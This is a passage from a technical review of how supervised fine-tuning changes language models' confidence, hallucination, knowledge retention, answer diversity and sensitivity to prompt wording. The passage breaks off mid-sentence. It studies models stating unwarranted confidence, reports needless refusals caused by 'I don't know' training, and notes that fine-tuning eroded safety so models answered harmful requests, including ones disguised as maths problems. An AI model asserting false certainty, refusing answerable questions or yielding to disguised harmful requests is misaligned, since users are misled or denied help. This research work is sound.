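A model can state an answer flatly ("The library opened in 1923") or hedge it ("probably the early 1920s, but I'm not sure"). Neither wording gives a numerical probability, so calibration has only a loose meaning here. Flat assertions should be right more often than hedged answers, and the model should say "I don't know" mainly when it would otherwise have been wrong.

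Stated confidence is a figure, as in "I am 90% sure". A model is calibrated in this sense if 90% of the answers it labels that way are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups the answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with a stated confidence of 90% and 40 with a stated confidence of 60%. If 42 answers in the first group (70%) and 20 in the second (50%) are right, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16.

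A low ECE doesn't make the figures useful. If the same model gave every answer 62% confidence, its ECE would be zero, since 62 of its 100 answers are right, but the figures wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 when every answer gets 62% and 0.60 with the model's original figures.

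Token probabilities are available even when an answer includes no statement of confidence. For one-word answers, calibration means that answers with a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. This doesn't work for longer answers, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, each with a low probability. Researchers then check only whether more probable answers tend to be better.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model from Google, claimed near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, although only 57.2% were right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, close to chance. A measure based on its first-token probabilities reached 0.701, so the model had usable information about its own errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues,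 2026) found similarly inflated confidence in two chat models with three billion parameters, whose ECEs on a set of factual questions were 0.492 and 0.570. Neither result identifies supervised fine-tuning as the cause, because the models had already been through several stages of training.

### Why unknown facts reward assertion

Suppose a training example asks when a small town's library opened, and the answer begins "It opened in 1923." The model has no information about the year. Before fine-tuning, it starts 30% of its answers to such questions with an admission of ignorance and the other 70% with "It", so its loss on the first token is 0.36. If fine-tuning cuts the admissions to 1%, that loss falls to 0.01. If the model assigns equal probability to a hundred possible years, its loss on the year stays at 4.6. The training loss falls because the model sounds more certain, although it predicts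 the year no better than before.

If every answer in the fine-tuning data is an assertion, a model can fit that pattern perfectly by always asserting. It might still learn to assert only when it has the relevant information, but nothing in the examples trains it to do so.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he divided hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) into two types, one of which he described as "pattern completion behavior" in which the model fails to express its uncertainty. He concluded that supervised learning is not enough to avoid the problem but that reinforcement learning can help, according to a summary on Upcarta, a site that collects recommended talks.

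In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested whether the answers a model is trained to give to unfamiliar questions determine how it responds to other unfamiliar questions. They measured familiarity by how well Llama 2 7B answered each question before fine-tuning, with only a few sample questions and answers in its prompt.

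In one experiment, a model was fine-tuned separately on two versions of a set of multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first version, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the second, the correct answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both resulting models answered familiar test questions well. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached half B and half C.

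They then fine-tuned the same base model on trivia questions in three ways. When they trained it only on correct answers, it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When they trained it to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", it gave that response more often as questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to questions at random, how often the model said "I don't know" no longer depended on how familiar the question was.

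This supports the core of Schulman's argument. When a model can't work out the answer, it gives the kind of answer that the unfamiliar training examples had, because learning to do so was the best available way to lower the loss on them. But the second version of the trivia experiment limits his conclusion, since supervised learning did teach the model to express uncertainty when the labels matched what it knew. Ordinary chat data lack such labels because the people or models who write the answers don't know what the trained model knows. The experiments used one fairly small model and very short answers, so the effect in long chat answers could be weaker or more complicated.

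### Unknown facts and the loss of known ones

Training a model on facts it doesn't know can also make it wrong about things it previously got right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, and simple questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

First, they sorted the questions by what the model knew. They gave it each question in ten different prompts, and for each prompt took its most probable answer and 16 random samples. They called a fact "unknown" if none of these answers was right, as happened for 36% of the questions. They called it "highly known" if the most probable answer was right in all ten prompts, and "maybe known" if it was right in only some. They then fine-tuned the model on equally large datasets with different mixtures of these categories and tested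 it on other questions.

The table compares accuracy at the best early checkpoint with accuracy after 50 epochs. The last two columns cover only test questions on highly known facts.

| Facts in the training data | All questions, early | All questions, 50 epochs | Highly known, early | Highly known, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
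| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs on unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the highly known questions wrong. By then it answered every training question correctly, so its training loss would have been very low.

The timing explains why the damage comes late. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. At the best early checkpoint it had learned only a few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the data made almost no difference to its accuracy. Across all the mixtures and epochs, a simple linear formula predicted accuracy well:

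$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where k and u are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as shares of the dataset. Each additional tenth of the dataset that consists of newly learned facts therefore costs about 0.8 percentage points. The pattern also held for types of question that didn't occur in the training data, although the coefficients were less than half as large. Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of giving ungrounded answers.

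A follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), suggests a different explanation. It repeated the experiment with two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and with Llama 3.1 8B, using equal numbers of highly known and unknown facts. The smallest model's accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. Its accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

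Kaplan and colleagues then taught the model invented facts about made-up places. Names that looked real, such as "Bergadena", caused heavy forgetting, while random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost none, even with a million new facts. The choice of names shouldn't matter if the main cause is a general habit of asserting. They conclude that the main cause is interference, in which new facts overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

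This is a serious problem for the behavioural explanation of lost knowledge, but not for Schulman's argument about uncertainty. The test measured whether the model still answered questions it had known the answers to, whereas Kang and colleagues studied how a model responded to questions it had never been able to answer. A model could also learn to make claims freely about strange codes without doing the same for ordinary names. The two effects probably occur together, since the same training example can both damage the model's knowledge of a related fact and make it less likely to admit ignorance.

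The damage looks smaller with realistic data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset. Its accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the highest value in any of the runs, but only 2.6 points below where it had started, at 79.5%. At an earlier checkpoint, its win rate on AlpacaEval, which is how often a judge preferred its answers, had risen from 38.8% to 50.5%. This complicates the advice to train past the lowest held-out loss. Later epochs may raise the win rate while the model forgets facts that the judge doesn't check, so a factual test should accompany the win rate.

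### Imitating a stronger model

Developers of open models encountered the gap between tone and knowledge when they began to fine-tune on ChatGPT's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) concluded that this training improved the style, persona and instruction following of open models such as LLaMA, but that the models still fell short on factuality, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing these weaknesses because the models sounded like ChatGPT.

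Off-policy data from a stronger model are especially likely to contain facts the student doesn't know, since the stronger model usually knows more. Better teachers and larger datasets have made imitation much more effective since 2023, as the Rufus-Air results show for mathematics. The paper is therefore best read as evidence of how easily people mistake style for competence.

### Token probabilities after fine-tuning

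Less evidence supports the claim that fine-tuning generally makes token probabilities overconfident. The broadest test is *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), which compared six models before and after supervised fine-tuning, from BART Base, a small older model, to Qwen 2.5 14B. It used three tasks (English-to-Afrikaans translation, question answering and school mathematics) and twelve ways of computing confidence from token probabilities or repeated answers, for 216 combinations of model, task and method.

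The study measures calibration with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). A program discards the answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. If confidence is informative, the average rises quickly. The PRR compares the area under this curve with the areas for discarding at random and for an oracle that always discards the worst answer first:

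$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{confidence}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

For example, a model might give two right answers, each scored 1, and two wrong answers, each scored 0. The oracle discards both wrong answers first, so the average quality of the remaining answers runs 0.5, 0.67, 1, 1, with a mean of 0.79. Discarding at random gives 0.5 throughout. If discarding by confidence removes a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one, the average runs 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 1, with a mean of 0.67. The PRR is (0.67 − 0.5) / (0.79 − 0.5), or about 0.57. A value of 1 matches the oracle, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means the model was more confident in its worse answers.

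After fine-tuning, the PRR was worse in 112 combinations (43 significantly) and better in 104 (47 significantly). The paper concludes that the direction of the change can't be predicted.

This near-even split is probably partly an artefact, because some of the twelve measures rise when the model becomes more confident and others, such as entropy, fall. According to an appendix, this is why the results for paired measures mirror each other. For BART on question answering, for example, the PRR rose by 0.626 when computed from average token probability and fell by 0.638 when computed from average entropy, although both reflect much the same change in the model. Average token probability became more informative in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five exceptions were in mathematics.

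The starting point is also a problem, because a pretrained model that has never seen the task may produce text that isn't an attempt at an answer. When the study instead used the model after one epoch as the baseline, the PRR was worse at the end of training in 110 combinations, but only two of these changes were significant.

The results for individual answers are more suggestive. From the first epoch to the end of training, Llama 3.1 8B became more confident while its answer got worse on 51% of the question-answering items, and less confident while its answer improved on only 12%. In one case, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39, but after fine-tuning it denied this with a score of 0.70. But for Flan-T5, another small older model, confidence fell while quality rose on 80% of the translations.

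Developers who use token probabilities to flag doubtful answers should therefore recheck those probabilities after every fine-tuning run. The study didn't test open-ended chat, where there is no single reference answer to score against.

### One example answer per prompt

Most chat datasets have one answer to each prompt. For each token in that answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives the token a probability of 1, even if other tokens would be equally good. Over many prompts, the model may learn to concentrate its probability on one answer, even on questions where it has little basis for favoring one.

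In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models on Alpaca and measured how much variety the models' answers lost. They had each model answer the same prompt several times and computed Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and phrases the answers share, so a higher score means less variety. A judge model also rated the quality of the answers from 0 to 5. The table gives results for three of the models on short instructions.

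| Model | Before SFT: overlap / quality | After ordinary SFT | After SFT with the TOFU loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 12.7 / 3.8 | 44.5 / 4.2 | 21.2 / 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2 / 3.5 | 44.5 / 4.2 | 20.9 / 4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.5 / 3.8 | 44.9 / 4.1 | 24.1 / 4.0 |

The overlap rose for all six models on the short instructions and for five of them on short stories, where it roughly doubled. The exception was Qwen3 8B, whose overlap on stories fell from 24.9 to 22.3. Its developer had already trained it further after pretraining, and it kept producing step-by-step reasoning, which may have distorted its starting score.

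Losing some of the variety probably did no harm, since the base models also wrote worse answers, and incoherent answers have little in common. But results with alternative loss functions suggest that much of the drop was avoidable. One of these, focal loss, multiplies each token's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct token. With γ set to 2, a token at 0.95 counts for 0.25% of its usual loss, while a token at 0.3 counts for 49%. Training therefore does less to raise the probability of tokens that are already likely. TOFU combines focal loss with a method that stops the model from sharpening its predictions too far. It roughly halved the overlap between answers on short instructions, with a small drop in judged quality.

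Klypa and Cherednichenko measured variety, not calibration, so their results don't show that the fine-tuned models were overconfident. But a loss of variety does make one common check less reliable. Developers often ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement among its answers as evidence that they are correct. If fine-tuning makes the answers alike whether or not they are correct, agreement is weaker evidence.

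### Filtering the data to what the model knows

Removing facts the model doesn't already know from the training data is one way to avoid teaching it to make ungrounded assertions. When Gekhman and colleagues did this, most of the later decline in accuracy disappeared. They report that the developers of Llama 3 also aligned their fine-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

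The filter shouldn't be too strict. Training only on highly known facts gave lower overall accuracy than training on facts the model only sometimes got right. The gap was largest on test questions about the latter kind of fact, at 60.1% versus 69.9%. A model apparently needs practice in retrieving facts it only partly knows.

Filtering also takes a lot of computation. Sorting the questions took 170 model answers per question, or more than 15 million in all. To filter long chat answers, a developer would have to extract each claim and test it separately, which Gekhman and colleagues didn't try.

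Stopping training early takes less work, and it helps because the model learns unknown facts late. Another option is to update only some of the model's parameters. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. The model still learned to answer in the right format, kept 93.1% accuracy on held-out known facts, and learned only 1% of the unknown ones.

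If the model needs to learn the new facts, a KL penalty can keep its predictions close to those of a copy saved after one epoch of training on known facts. With this penalty, the model learned the new facts almost as well as in ordinary training, and its accuracy on held-out known facts fell by only about two percentage points from its peak. Both methods also worked on Alpaca, where the models ended with higher factual accuracy than before training. Neither method teaches the model to say when it doesn't know something.

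### Admitting ignorance, and refusing too often

A developer can teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something by keeping the training questions it can't answer and replacing their answers with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the dataset with equal numbers of known and unknown facts. They report the share of questions the model answered and its accuracy on those, which together show how many of every 100 questions it got right, got wrong or left unanswered.

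| Answers to unknown training questions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, early checkpoint | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", early checkpoint | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| Correct answer, 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know", 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the early checkpoint, accuracy on answered questions rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. Per 100 questions, the model gave about 35 fewer wrong answers, but also nearly seven fewer right ones, most of which probably turned into needless refusals. The change is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good, which is easily true for drug doses but perhaps not for trivia.

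The risk of needless refusal grows when the "I don't know" labels don't match the questions the model can't answer. If a developer takes these labels from a weaker model, the model being trained learns to refuse questions it could have answered. Labels from human writers cause the same problem because they reflect gaps in the writers' knowledge. In the extreme case, Kang and colleagues assigned labels at random, and the model refused familiar questions as readily as unfamiliar ones. Even labels that match at first go out of date when later training changes which questions the model can answer. Developers who add such examples should therefore count refusals on questions the model previously answered correctly, as well as errors on those it didn't.

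In chat, refusing to answer at all is also often the wrong response to partial ignorance. A user who asks for a short history of a town may be well served by an answer that covers the main events and says the date of the library's opening is uncertain. Questions about a single fact can't test whether a model gives this kind of partial answer.

Reinforcement learning lets the developer directly set the trade-off between guessing and admitting ignorance. In one experiment by Kang and colleagues, the model gained 2 points for a right answer, lost 3 for a wrong one, and got 0 for admitting ignorance. Answering therefore raised its expected score only if it had more than a 60% chance of being right, and the trained model increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions. When it also lost 3 points for admitting ignorance, the model guessed instead, since a random guess among four options loses only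 1.75 points on average.

This agrees with Schulman's view that reinforcement learning can help, but only if the rewards are accurate. For long answers, the rewards usually have to come from a reward model, which may not have learned the facts either. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model's ratings of unfamiliar claims also depend on the unfamiliar examples in its training data. If those examples were all correct, it tended to rate unfamiliar claims as correct, which would reward the chat model for making them up.

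### Training a model to state its confidence

A developer can train the model to state its confidence as a number instead of making a yes-or-no admission of uncertainty. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each GSM8K training question ten times. The percentage of correct answers became the confidence label for that question, so seven correct answers gave a label of 70. They then trained the model to state this number after its answer, and computed the loss only on the tokens of the confidence statement.

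| Model and test | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 0.207 | 0.057 | 68.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harder mathematics | 0.473 | 0.178 | 41.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, school science | 0.225 | 0.065 | 65.4% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 0.193 | 0.055 | 67.9% | 69.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, harder mathematics | 0.379 | 0.259 | 55.0% | 56.4% |
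| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, school science | 0.166 | 0.111 | 52.1% | 56.8% |

Calibration improved in every case, including on two tests that weren't part of the training. Accuracy also rose, possibly because the models wrote longer solutions and checked more of them. Part of the improvement in ECE doesn't require self-knowledge, because a model that always reports near-total confidence can lower its ECE just by reporting less. When Jang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, the Llama model's ECE on GSM8K still fell to about half its value before training, only 0.05 worse than with the true labels. The AUROC is better evidence of self-knowledge, and it rose from 0.51 to 0.81 with the true labels.

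Cacioli's study of Gemma 3 4B shows how a seemingly reasonable filter can ruin this method. He registered the procedure and success criteria before collecting the evaluation data. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and he converted the number of right answers to each question into a label between 5% and 95%. To avoid training on wrong answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions for which the model's most common answer was right.

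The method failed. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, its accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%, and it gave near-maximum confidence slightly more often than before. The model had answered most questions right all ten times or wrong all ten times, so the filter removed almost every example with a low label, and training on the remaining examples taught the model to say "95%" regardless of the question.

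Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter, a step he hadn't registered and describes as exploratory. The AUROC rose to 0.774. The model's stated confidence was now either 5% or 95% for nearly every answer, and it was right in 22.3% of the 5% cases and 77.1% of the 95% cases. These scores separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but they are poorly calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy was again low, at 49.7%. Wrong answers in the training data are unlikely to be the main reason, because the filtered run used only right ones and accuracy fell just as much. Jang and colleagues may have avoided this drop in accuracy by leaving the answers themselves out of the loss.

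As a control, Cacioli trained another copy of the model on the same unfiltered questions and answers but shuffled the confidence labels among them. The training loss ended at about 0.11 with either set of labels, since the model could memorise both. On new questions, the AUROC was 0.774 with the true labels and 0.501 with the shuffled ones.

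## How fine-tuning changes sensitivity to wording and format

Two models with the same training loss can respond differently when a user words a request in a new way. This can happen because datasets for a single task often put the same instruction before every example.

Suppose a developer has 5,000 product reviews, each with the label "positive" or "negative", and puts "Classify the sentiment of this review" before every one. Write w₀ for that instruction, x for a review and y for its label. Leaving aside the end-of-turn marker, the training loss is

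$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(y_i \mid w_0, x_i)$$

Every term in the training loss uses the instruction w₀, with no other wording. One model might label reviews correctly however the user asks, while another might do so only after those exact words and write a reply to the customer when someone asks "Is this customer happy?" If both models give the same probabilities after w₀, they have the same training loss and the same loss on held-out examples with that instruction.

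How a fine-tuned model responds to new wordings depends on how much each training update carries over to them. Much of the update usually carries over, because pretrained models process paraphrases in similar ways. But training loss can fall without this, so any wording that all the examples share can become a cue for the whole behaviour, as can the template's markers, its line breaks and a shared system prompt.

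### A fixed instruction as a cue

*Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) found that, on average, instruction-tuned models scored better with a wrong instruction from their training data than with a correct one they had never seen. Some of the wrong instructions came from a different task that needed the same type of output. Unfamiliar instructions sometimes lowered scores by more than 10 points.

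Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, isolated the effect with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned models on 3,981 positions, each with the correct move, and called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" in every prompt. In one test, they instead instructed the model to answer 1 for up, 2 for down, 3 for left and 4 for right. Success under the new instruction rose briefly during training and then fell to almost zero.

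A score of zero could mean that the model had lost the ability to solve the puzzle. To check, Lin and colleagues kept the prompt that asked for numbers but changed the scoring so that only the original words counted as correct. The model then scored close to its level on ordinary puzzles. It could still find the right move, but it gave the move in the original words even though the prompt asked for numbers.

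They found the same with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game from Chu and colleagues' study, although Qwen2.5-7B still followed the new card values some of the time. This makes it more likely that Chu and colleagues' navigation model also kept its spatial ability and simply went on answering in compass directions.

### What changes when the template changes

Someone may also run a model with a chat template other than the one used in fine-tuning, for example because their software is set up for another model. This changes the tokens around the user's message but not the message itself. The table shows an invented example where the user asks for the capital of Australia.

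| Part of the sequence | Template in training | Template in use |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | a marker that opens the user's turn, the word "user", a line break | the plain-text heading "Question", a colon |
| The question | "What is the capital of Australia?" | "What is the capital of Australia?" |
| Between question and answer | an end-of-turn marker, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the word "assistant", a line break | a line break, the plain-text heading "Answer", a colon |
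| Where the software stops | at the end-of-turn marker | at a different end-of-text marker |

In training, the model always predicted the first word of an answer right after the word "assistant" and a line break, but in use it has to predict that word after a colon. The internal values for the question's tokens also differ, because the model computes each token's values from everything that comes before it. If a template uses markers from another model's vocabulary, the tokenizer may split each one into several ordinary tokens, such as brackets and letters.

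The mismatch in the last row can look like verbosity. The model finishes its answer with one end-of-turn marker, but the software is set to stop at a different one, so generation continues. The model may then write the user's next question and answer that as well.

### Early studies of formats and templates

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much small formatting choices affect accuracy. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent prompt formats by changing capitalization, spacing, separators and list numbering, such as turning "Passage:" into "PASSAGE:". For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled ten formats and recorded the spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

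The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The spread persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and instruction tuning. Formatting could also change which of two models scored higher. When either the 13-billion- or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 beat the other by at least two points in one format, it lost by at least two points in another format about 14% of the time.

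These models are now old, and Sclar and colleagues made only a limited comparison between models with and without instruction tuning. A few months later, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of the fine-tuning template directly in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K separately with each of five templates and tested each resulting model with all five. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

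| Template in fine-tuning | Tested with the same template | Worst other template | Best other template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal plain text | 33.0 | 23.8 | 31.9 |
| Alpaca's plain-text template | 34.0 | 6.1 | 32.2 |
| Minimal chat markers | 33.4 | 20.8 | 30.0 |
| Alpaca's template inside chat markers | 33.1 | 7.5 | 32.5 |
| Chat markers with a safety prompt | 33.5 | 20.9 | 31.6 |

The original model scored between 6.5% and 20.6%, depending on the template. Each of the five fine-tuned models scored 33% or 34% with its own training template, so a developer who tested only with those templates would find them equally good. But with the minimal plain-text template, both models trained on a version of Alpaca's template scored below the original model's 15.3%. The other three beat the original model with every template. Every mismatch between training and test templates lowered the score, but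 only some left the fine-tuned model no better than the original.

Lyu and colleagues mainly studied safety. They had GPT-4 grade responses to 400 harmful requests from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and measured the share that scored 5. With a safety prompt (a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, respectful and safe), the original model's rate was 0%. After fine-tuning on mathematics with the same prompt, it was 18.1%. When they left the prompt out of fine-tuning and added it only in use, the rate was 1.1%, and the mathematics score dropped from 33.5% to 30.0%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the harmfulness rate was 27.0% after fine-tuning with the safety prompt and 4.5% after fine-tuning without it.

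The safety prompt may have stopped making refusal more likely because every mathematics example showed it followed by an answer that did what the user asked. Lyu and colleagues say they don't yet understand the mechanism. Mixing refusals into the training data also brought the rate of harmful responses close to zero for direct requests, but it worked less well for harmful requests written to look like mathematics problems. The model still gave a harmful response to 12 of 100 such requests when the safety prompt was present in both fine-tuning and use, and to 4 of 100 when it was present only in use.

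### Sensitivity to paraphrases before and after fine-tuning

Neither study measured how ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's response to paraphrases. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, did so by testing the same models before and after training. He defined instruction sensitivity as the standard deviation of a model's score across K wordings of the same instruction:

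$$S(\theta) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(M(\theta, I_k) - \bar{M}\big)^2}$$

Here M(θ, I_k) is the score of model θ with wording I_k, and M̄ is the average over all wordings. A model that scores 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74 with three wordings has a sensitivity of 0.02, while one that scores 0.30 with all three has a sensitivity of zero. Sensitivity therefore means little without the average score.

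The main task used MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and text passages. The model judged whether a passage was relevant to a query, and its judgments determined the ranking of 100 candidate passages. Choi scored the ranking with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten.

He fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages, using one fixed instruction per run and three random seeds. Instruction A was a short question about whether the passage answered the query. Instruction B added a long definition that excluded passages merely on the same topic. He then tested every model with ten other wordings, which GPT-5.5 drafted and he checked by hand.

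| Model | Sensitivity before | After training with A | After training with B | Average score: before / A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 | 0.37 / 0.52 / 0.50 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 | 0.64 / 0.72 / 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 | 0.71 / 0.74 / 0.73 |

Fine-tuning with either instruction reduced sensitivity by more than half in the two smaller models. Scores for different wordings moved closer together because the worst wording had far more room to improve. In the 1.7B model, training with A raised the score from 0.20 to 0.48 for the wording that was worst before training, and from 0.48 to 0.54 for the one that was best.

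The 8B model was already fairly steady, and training lowered its sensitivity with instruction A but raised it with instruction B. Choi recalculated the results on 10,000 random resamples of the test queries to check which changes could be due to the choice of queries. Neither change was reliable on its own, but the difference between them was, at 0.0103 (95% interval 0.0021 to 0.0173). This is possible because both changes are measured from the same original model, so uncertainty about that model's sensitivity cancels out when one change is subtracted from the other.

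A third instruction, similar to B but shorter, gave almost the same difference from A (0.0106), and the direction was the same for all three seeds. But with only three training instructions, Choi can't tell whether B's length, its stricter definition or something unusual about A caused the difference.

A single wording also had a large influence. After training with B, the 8B model did worst with the shortest test instruction, "Does the passage answer the query?" plus the two labels. Its score with that wording fell from 0.702 to 0.690, while the average over all ten rose. The standard deviation of the other nine scores is about 0.013, close to the original model's sensitivity. With only ten paraphrases, one can therefore change the conclusion.

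Choi's checks on other models of similar size gave mixed results, so size alone evidently doesn't determine the effect. Gemma 2 9B started at 0.0086 and fell to 0.0059 with A and 0.0083 with B. A did better than B, as in Qwen3 8B, but the difference of 0.0024 was not reliable. Mistral 7B went from 0.0174 to 0.0165 with A and 0.0155 with B. B did slightly better there, but that difference was not reliable either.

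### Free generation and forced choice

A model's measured sensitivity to wording and format can depend on how a researcher obtains its answers. In free generation, the model writes its answer, and a program looks for the label in the text. In forced choice, the program instead picks the permitted label to which the model assigns the highest probability.

Choi compared the two on ESCI, a dataset of product searches, after fine-tuning Qwen3 8B to judge whether a product matched a query. He trained one set of models with wording 1 of the instruction and another with wording 10.

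| Scoring method | Sensitivity before | After training with wording 1 | After training with wording 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Fine-tuning seemed to make the model more sensitive under free generation, but under forced choice, sensitivity fell slightly in one case and hardly changed in the other. Average accuracy was similar under both methods, and the model wrote a valid label more than 99.8% of the time, so badly formatted answers can't explain the difference in sensitivity results.

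The methods can disagree even when every answer is valid. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Irrelevant" into "Ir" and "relevant" but keeps "Relevant" whole. The model gives "Ir" a probability of 0.51 and "Relevant" 0.49, and after "Ir" it gives "relevant" 0.9. If it always takes the most probable token, it writes "Irrelevant". Forced choice compares 0.51 × 0.9 = 0.46 with 0.49 and picks "Relevant". In a case this close, a small change in wording could change the answer under one method and not the other. Choi doesn't identify the cause of the discrepancy, and the changes are about as small as those at 8B on MS MARCO, so chance may account for some of it.

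The product-search results also give fairly direct evidence that the training wording acts as a cue, because the ten test wordings included the two used in training. After training with wording 1, accuracy under free generation rose by 5.5 points with that wording and by an average of only 1.1 points with the other nine. Most of what the model had learned was therefore available only when the prompt used the training wording. After training with wording 10, the corresponding gains were 3.1 and 1.2 points. Under forced choice, the training wording also gained more than the average of the other nine in both cases.

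### Does fine-tuning make models brittle or steadier?

Several results suggest that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to prompt wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measured 50 open models and named supervised fine-tuning as one of four factors that reduce prompt sensitivity. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) argue in *PAFT* that training with a fixed prompt undermines robustness. But in their experiments, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B with one fixed prompt lowered the standard deviation of scores across 50 unfamiliar prompts on all five tests, from an average of 8.4 points to 4.8.

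The paper is right that a standard deviation of 4.8 points is still a problem. A model can be much steadier after fine-tuning than before and still not be steady enough to rely on. In one of the paper's examples, two prompts that differed by a single word gave accuracies of 86.3% and 66.9%.

The strongest evidence for brittleness comes from Lin and colleagues, who changed what the instruction required, whereas Choi and Wei and colleagues changed only how it was worded. A model that ignored its instructions would get the same score with every paraphrase, and so have a sensitivity of zero, but it would fail whenever the rules changed. Low sensitivity to paraphrasing can therefore mean either that the model understands every wording or that it ignores the instructions, and paraphrases alone can't distinguish the two.

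Fine-tuning is likely to make a model more consistent across wordings when the model starts out unreliable at the task and the new wordings ask for the same thing as the original. It is likely to make the model brittle when the new wording calls for a different answer, or when the template differs from the training template in certain ways. When the model is already consistent, fine-tuning has little room to improve it, and the choice of training instruction can make it either more or less consistent.

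These results may not fully apply to chat. Choi fine-tuned models that had already been instruction-tuned, so his results show the effect of adding a specialised task to a finished chat model. The answers were one-word relevance judgments, so they don't show whether the length, tone or confidence of an open-ended answer varies with the wording. Users also often add instructions that should change the answer, such as "in one sentence" or "in French", and a model that has learned to ignore wording will handle those badly.

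### Training on varied instructions

The obvious remedy for a fixed instruction is to vary it. Wei and colleagues' method, called prompt-agnostic fine-tuning or PAFT, works as follows:

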